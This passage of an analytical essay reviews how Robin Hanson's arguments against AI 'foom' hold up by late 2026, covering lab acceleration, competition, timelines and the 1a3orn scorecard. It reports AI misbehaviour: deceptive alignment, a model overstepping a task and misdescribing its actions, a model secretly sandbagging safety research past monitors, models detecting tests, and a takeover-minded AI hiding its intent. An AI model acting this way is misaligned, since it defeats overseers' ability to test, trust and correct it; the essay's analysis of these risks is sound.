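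A speed-up like this needn't come from self-improvement. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then applied two years of human research all at once, followed by larger training runs. If so, many small innovations produced what looks like one large jump.

Anthropic's acceleration may have an ordinary cause too. A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread started in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because it adopted the same kind of training later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the acceleration on three of its four measures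 to reasoning models. METR had seen internal evidence, but Anthropic had it redact most of what METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

Hanson's observation that AI systems did basically no self-improvement was reasonable in 2022 but is now out of date. AI has also begun to do some of the design and testing work that he said a foom would need. But people still direct the work, and a doubling in the speed of progress at one company is far less than twenty doublings relative to the whole world.

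### The gap between the leading companies

Hanson's other observation from 2022, that the best systems are only slightly ahead of the next best, has held up better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI took the lead for a while by speeding up in 2024, and Anthropic later caught up by speeding up too.

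However, these comparisons mostly cover models that companies have released. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that companies have stronger models in-house and can run them with far more computing power than the public can. Companies also try to keep their methods secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". But Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data knowing it would help competitors see where the company stood.

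Small gaps could also widen if growth became much faster. Suppose two companies are on the same path, with one a month ahead. If their systems' capabilities double every three months, the leader's system is always about 26% more capable. If they double every week, it is about twenty times as capable. Hanson's evidence of close competition is therefore reassuring at the growth rates he expected, but much less so at the rates Yudkowsky had in mind.

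### Would testing catch it?

Hanson trusted ordinary testing to reveal wrong goals during the decade-long transition he expected. Critics doubted this because of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as its makers want during testing while holding different goals.

One reader of the 2023 post asked Hanson to address several such concerns, including the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own. He replied that he thought he understood these ideas, but that the reader seemed to want him to take "a public test" on them even if they weren't directly relevant to his argument. Another reader thought the possibility of a system with its own goals was clearly relevant, because to trust testing as he did, Hanson would have to believe either that deceptive systems were unlikely to arise or that people would find them fairly easily. The reader asked for his reasons,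 but Hanson did not say which he believed.

He had come closer to an answer in the discussion under *Foom Update*. A reader objected that Hanson was focusing on values changing during a foom, when the main danger was a mistake in an AI's original values. Hanson replied that he had in mind values that work well in familiar situations and become deadly once a system is much more capable. He thought that if many people were using the system as it gradually improved, they would usually get many warnings. This is a good argument about honest mistakes, but it's weaker for a system that understands what its makers want to see, because it would have a reason to behave well while they could still correct it.

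Another reader of the 2023 post argued that deceptive AIs could harm people without foom. If people gradually handed power to AIs that only appeared to share their goals, competition might favour the AIs that stopped spending resources on humans. In this scenario, no project has to outgrow the world or keep an innovation secret, so most of Hanson's conditions no longer offer any protection.

By late 2026 there was evidence on both sides. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the tests found the model could do more than a user had asked and then misdescribe its own actions. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety,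 according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The developer tested a system, found a problem and held it back, which is roughly what Hanson expected.

But in November 2026 OpenAI also reported that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. That same month, an entry in METR's *Notes* described how Girit, Hariharan and Shor had used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because a test environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

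Neither finding shows that a model has secret long-term plans, but they weaken Hanson's argument that a decade is enough time, because more years of testing help only if the tests show how a system behaves when it doesn't detect a test. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, drew a more cautious conclusion than Hanson, writing that given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan also discussed how companies could use pretraining loss to help set limits before that point.

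## Whose predictions held up, and has Hanson changed his mind since?

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced ChatGPT and nearly all other recent AI. Gwern Branwen, a writer known for an early essay on how neural networks improve as they get larger, accused Hanson of having denied that deep learning could scale up or apply what it learned on one task to another. Hanson replied that Gwern had not quoted anything he had said.

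Gwern's charge was too broad, but it was partly right. Hanson's own words support him on scale. After the 2011 debate he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". His record on transfer is weaker. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he expected AI systems to be on average about as specialised as human workers, which doesn't rule out one system learning many jobs. But in the original debate he had called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He also expected AIs that could use Cyc, Lenat's hand-entered store of facts, to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. Language models later learned from ordinary writing without Cyc.

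### A scorecard from 2023

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which examines claims from MIRI's e-book of the debate that later events could test. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened. 1a3orn left out foom itself because nothing had tested it yet.

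| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or ems? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter more than computing power? | Yes, much more | No | Hanson |
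| Does an AI need what people already know? | Not much, with the right architecture | Yes, a great deal | Unclear |
| How many insights stand between AI and human level? | About ten, perhaps one or two | Many, mostly small | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though weighting the questions differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight might call it a tie, but 1a3orn thought the question about computing power mattered more.

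Readers objected to the method as well as the results. One pointed out that judging afterwards whose outlook seems to fit events better is different from checking recorded forecasts. Another compared the exercise to astrology, because people still disagreed about what the predictions had meant after the time to test them had passed. 1a3orn partly agreed, having found it painful to extract clear predictions from 700 pages. The scorecard is best read as evidence about the premises of each man's argument, some of which are easier to judge than others.

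The prediction about Cyc was the easiest to judge. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, whatever their own design. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in a system with a random label and seeing what the system could still do. A chess program would play exactly as before. Cyc, he thought, could perhaps still count and check some simple logic, but would have no knowledge of the real world. One commenter thought 1a3orn had judged Hanson too leniently here. The commenter argued that Hanson admired Cyc because he expected intelligence to need custom engineering for many separate skills, and that on this theory deep learning should not have worked at all. The objection seems right to me about Cyc, but Hanson's more general claim, that AI needs a great deal of knowledge, held up better than his guess about how AI would acquire that knowledge.

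Yudkowsky's prediction about computing power held up badly. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. But the computing power that developers used to train leading systems doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. 1a3orn dated the change to AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognising images. Its makers wrote it to run on graphics chips, which let them build a much larger network and train it in a week.

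Some commenters still thought algorithms had been underrated. One compared sending modern chips back to 2008 with sending back only the research papers of the following decade. The commenter argued that researchers with only the papers would have got a long way on the hardware they had, and would have known what hardware to buy next. Another noted that a good language model can run on a laptop once it has been trained. 1a3orn answered that models of that size were much less capable than the best ones and could not keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind. The time-travel example shows that the algorithms were necessary, but not that anyone would have found them without the chips to test them on. Yudkowsky's argument required an AI to make great progress in a basement without buying more hardware.

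### Can one AI use what another has learned?

The answer affects whether a leading project would keep its gains to itself. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, so their later thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Hanson answered that new technologies start with many different designs and then settle on a few, which makes sharing easier.

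Designs had settled by 2023, when most leading systems used one type of neural network, the transformer. An improvement to it could help with speech, images and text. 1a3orn also pointed out that developers routinely reuse parts of one network in another, and that people had merged two image generators by averaging the numbers inside them.

Several commenters sided with Yudkowsky on this point. One wrote that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and throw away a surprising amount of earlier work. Another said that there seemed to be no way for two language models to improve each other's internal concepts directly. A third cited research in which averaging had worked for language models too, but agreed that the models had to start from the same point and share their early training. That requirement excludes most pairs of models from rival companies.

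But rivals can also train their own models on the text a leading model writes. Hobbyists were already doing this with GPT-4, giving small models some of its abilities without access to its internals. This is slower and less complete than copying a file, but it works between companies, and the leader can prevent it only by restricting who uses its system. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth than 1a3orn allowed on the narrow question of whether AIs can exchange thoughts, but Hanson was right that competitors can learn from the leader, which matters most for foom.

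### Human knowledge and big insights

1a3orn didn't name a winner on the question about human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but DeepMind's later StarCraft II program needed human play to get started, and language models are trained on a large share of everything people have written. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credited more people with work on its data than on its architecture. One commenter thought Hanson should get this point, because the most useful systems of 2023 relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge.

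Whether GPT-4 supported Hanson's view of insights depended largely on what counts as an insight. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things, which fits Hanson's view. A commenter replied that the transformer was a very simple idea, and that GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with far more computing power and the engineering needed to use it. The commenter offered to bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with simple code and at most two new insights.

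Yudkowsky thought that events had gone further in his direction than he had argued. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because systems such as GPT-3 had simpler architectures and more general abilities than he had expected when he was debating Hanson. Yudkowsky remembered arguing that people can design cars without having a part of the brain for car design, but 1a3orn searched the e-book and did not find this argument. Yudkowsky did predict in the e-book that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but that prediction is about the breadth of its abilities, not the simplicity of its design.

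His reading is still a fair point against Hanson, who had expected success to come from combining many specialised parts, but it is weaker support for foom. A large company can build a simple architecture that needs enormous amounts of data and hardware, and its competitors can see roughly how it did so.

### Which calls look different in 2026

The commenter's remark that AI mostly doesn't produce new knowledge is out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Such models learned from human writing first, so Hanson was right that the accumulated content would matter. But they have still gone beyond what people know, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

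The case that AI progress comes from many small insights is a little weaker than in 2023. Training models to reason at length was one fairly distinct idea, and it may explain much of the recent acceleration. But it did not put one company permanently ahead. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic caught up by adopting the same kind of training, then the improvement spread as Hanson predicted, though it took about a year.

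The evidence on computing power also favours Hanson less clearly than it once seemed to. Davidson's reading of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that better algorithms can do more on their own than the experience of 2012 to 2020 implied. But that acceleration happened at a company with vast data centres, and nobody has come close to the desktop-scale AI that Yudkowsky envisioned.

### Centuries or years?

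Hanson's 2023 post looks most likely to be wrong about when advanced AI will arrive, which none of the seven questions in 1a3orn's review covers. He expected the jump to a much faster economy sometime in "the next few centuries". Yudkowsky had once said of timing, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". By 2025 he was more definite. In *The Problem*, which he co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

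In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts about AI and found that most people had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on other questions) missed by the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

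Todd did not score Hanson's forecast, at least in any form that eighteen months could test. Revenue and test scores also differ from world economic growth, which AI has barely affected so far. But superforecasters, like Hanson, usually start from past rates of change, and this time that method made their forecasts badly wrong. Someone who uses the same method for a forecast spanning centuries should probably be less confident in it.

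Hanson explained part of his reasoning to AI Impacts in 2019. He said nobody had a good sense of how much research remained before human-level AI. If progress comes in small steps and we can't tell how far along we are, he argued, we have no particular reason to think we are five years from the end rather than somewhere near the middle. He also distrusted AI researchers' estimates of fifty years, because researchers gave different answers when the question was reworded, for example to ask when most people would lose their jobs.

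That was sensible in 2019, and five years later AI had not reached human level. But the argument depends on ignorance, and we are now less ignorant. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) says he has some conservative instincts that favour clear trends over speculation. He thinks these might have supported long timelines five or ten years ago, but is no longer sure that they do. This is awkward for Hanson because he reasons in the same way. He can still reply that the trend that counts is AI's share of the economy, not its performance, which revives the foom debate's old dispute over which past events to use.

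Recent moods about AI timelines are a poor guide in either direction. According to the podcast host Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and thought they needed another decade. Wiblin was finishing a piece on why everyone's timelines had lengthened when opinion suddenly reversed. He still gave four reasons why long timelines remain possible.

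People who now expect very fast progress don't necessarily expect foom in Hanson's sense. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026), many people working on AI safety think that AI will do most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. This view doesn't require one project to outgrow all the others. Hanson has predicted since the 1990s that the whole economy will accelerate enormously, so he could accept much of the claim about radical change while rejecting the dates.

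### AIs as descendants

After "AI Risk, Again", Hanson gave more attention to a moral argument. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an April 2023 essay in Quillette, he treated AIs as humanity's descendants, whose values will differ from ours as our grandchildren's will. He had begun to make this comparison in 2022 in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, where he likened the worry that AI will upset society's values to worries about immigrants, or about young people with too much freedom to question tradition. He thought people with this worry should try to slow social change in general rather than single out AI.

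Hanson came to think the best single explanation of why people disagree about AI risk was that some of them "other" the AIs more, treating them as an alien group to fear and control. He didn't think "hate" and "intolerance" were too strong as words for this attitude. The philosopher Carlsmith (2024) examined the accusation at length in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. Carlsmith thought Hanson was especially alert to the danger that people frightened of AI would seek too much control, and right to notice a tension with liberal ideals of tolerance.

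The comparison with grandchildren has limits. Grandchildren usually inherit after their grandparents die, and they depend on their elders for years while their values form. In an economy that doubles every few months, several generations' worth of change at today's pace could happen within a few years, to people who are still alive and own things that AIs could use. Hanson acknowledged in 2022 that AI might speed up the drift of values. Most of the people he was criticising also worried that AIs might rob or kill them, and a person can object to that while accepting that descendants will have strange tastes.

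One reader thought Carlsmith had missed a better part of Hanson's argument, which is that AIs need not form a single group. Clever people could band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they don't see themselves as on the same side. If AIs are similarly divided, humans could find allies among them. Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to coordinate with one another, which Hanson has called quite implausible. Neither position has much direct evidence. Copies of one model, or models that one company trained in the same way, might have more in common than clever people do.

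### The debate with Shapira and after

Hanson kept writing about AI that spring. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, which he had published by 19 May 2023, opens with a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults. *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI* followed a few days later and asks readers to picture a future where people somehow permanently prevent any AI that might take control. Hanson also made his case in interviews. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, came away "much more optimistic" that his children would reach adulthood.

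In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who had written *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* the year before. Shapira thought that to get Hanson worried, someone would have to convince him to track a different metric. Hanson's usual metric is economic, and in 2022 he noted that AI made up less than 5% of the economy and had a long way to go before it contributed much. Shapira objected that a superintelligent AI could build a highly productive economy of its own from scratch, regardless of the human economy, so AI's share of present business would give little warning.

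They had already argued about a smaller version of this in 2023. When a commenter complained that companies test software badly, Hanson answered that nearly every business tracks its revenue closely and would quickly notice if customers began to leave. The commenter replied that an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to behave badly enough to hurt revenue beforehand. That seems correct, and under Hanson's own growth model, total output would give little warning either.

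A reader of Shapira's account proposed a compromise in which a company would train a new model, keep it cut off from the outside world, and have people and the previous generation of models study it before release. This keeps Hanson's principle of learning from real systems without releasing them first. It still relies on tests that the new model can't recognize as tests.

The "probability of doom" figures often quoted for Hanson conflict, partly because they describe different events. He might welcome a future in which AIs peacefully replace humans and then settle the stars, while Yudkowsky would consider it a catastrophe. In 2008, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly overpowering the world at under 1%. That was not an estimate of the chance that humanity dies out, and neither "AI Risk, Again" nor *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* gives one.

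Most of the twelve posts Hanson published on his blog between 18 September and 26 October 2026 concern morality and what he calls cultural drift, the tendency of societies to change their values without any check on whether the new ones work. One post, *Don't Other AIs* (25 September), is about AI. It begins with Hanson asking a chatbot, Grok 4.6, to summarise how people usually treat outsiders, and it shows that he was still making the argument about othering three years after the Quillette essay. None of the twelve titles mentions foom, timelines or jobs, but that is weak evidence about what he now believes on those subjects.
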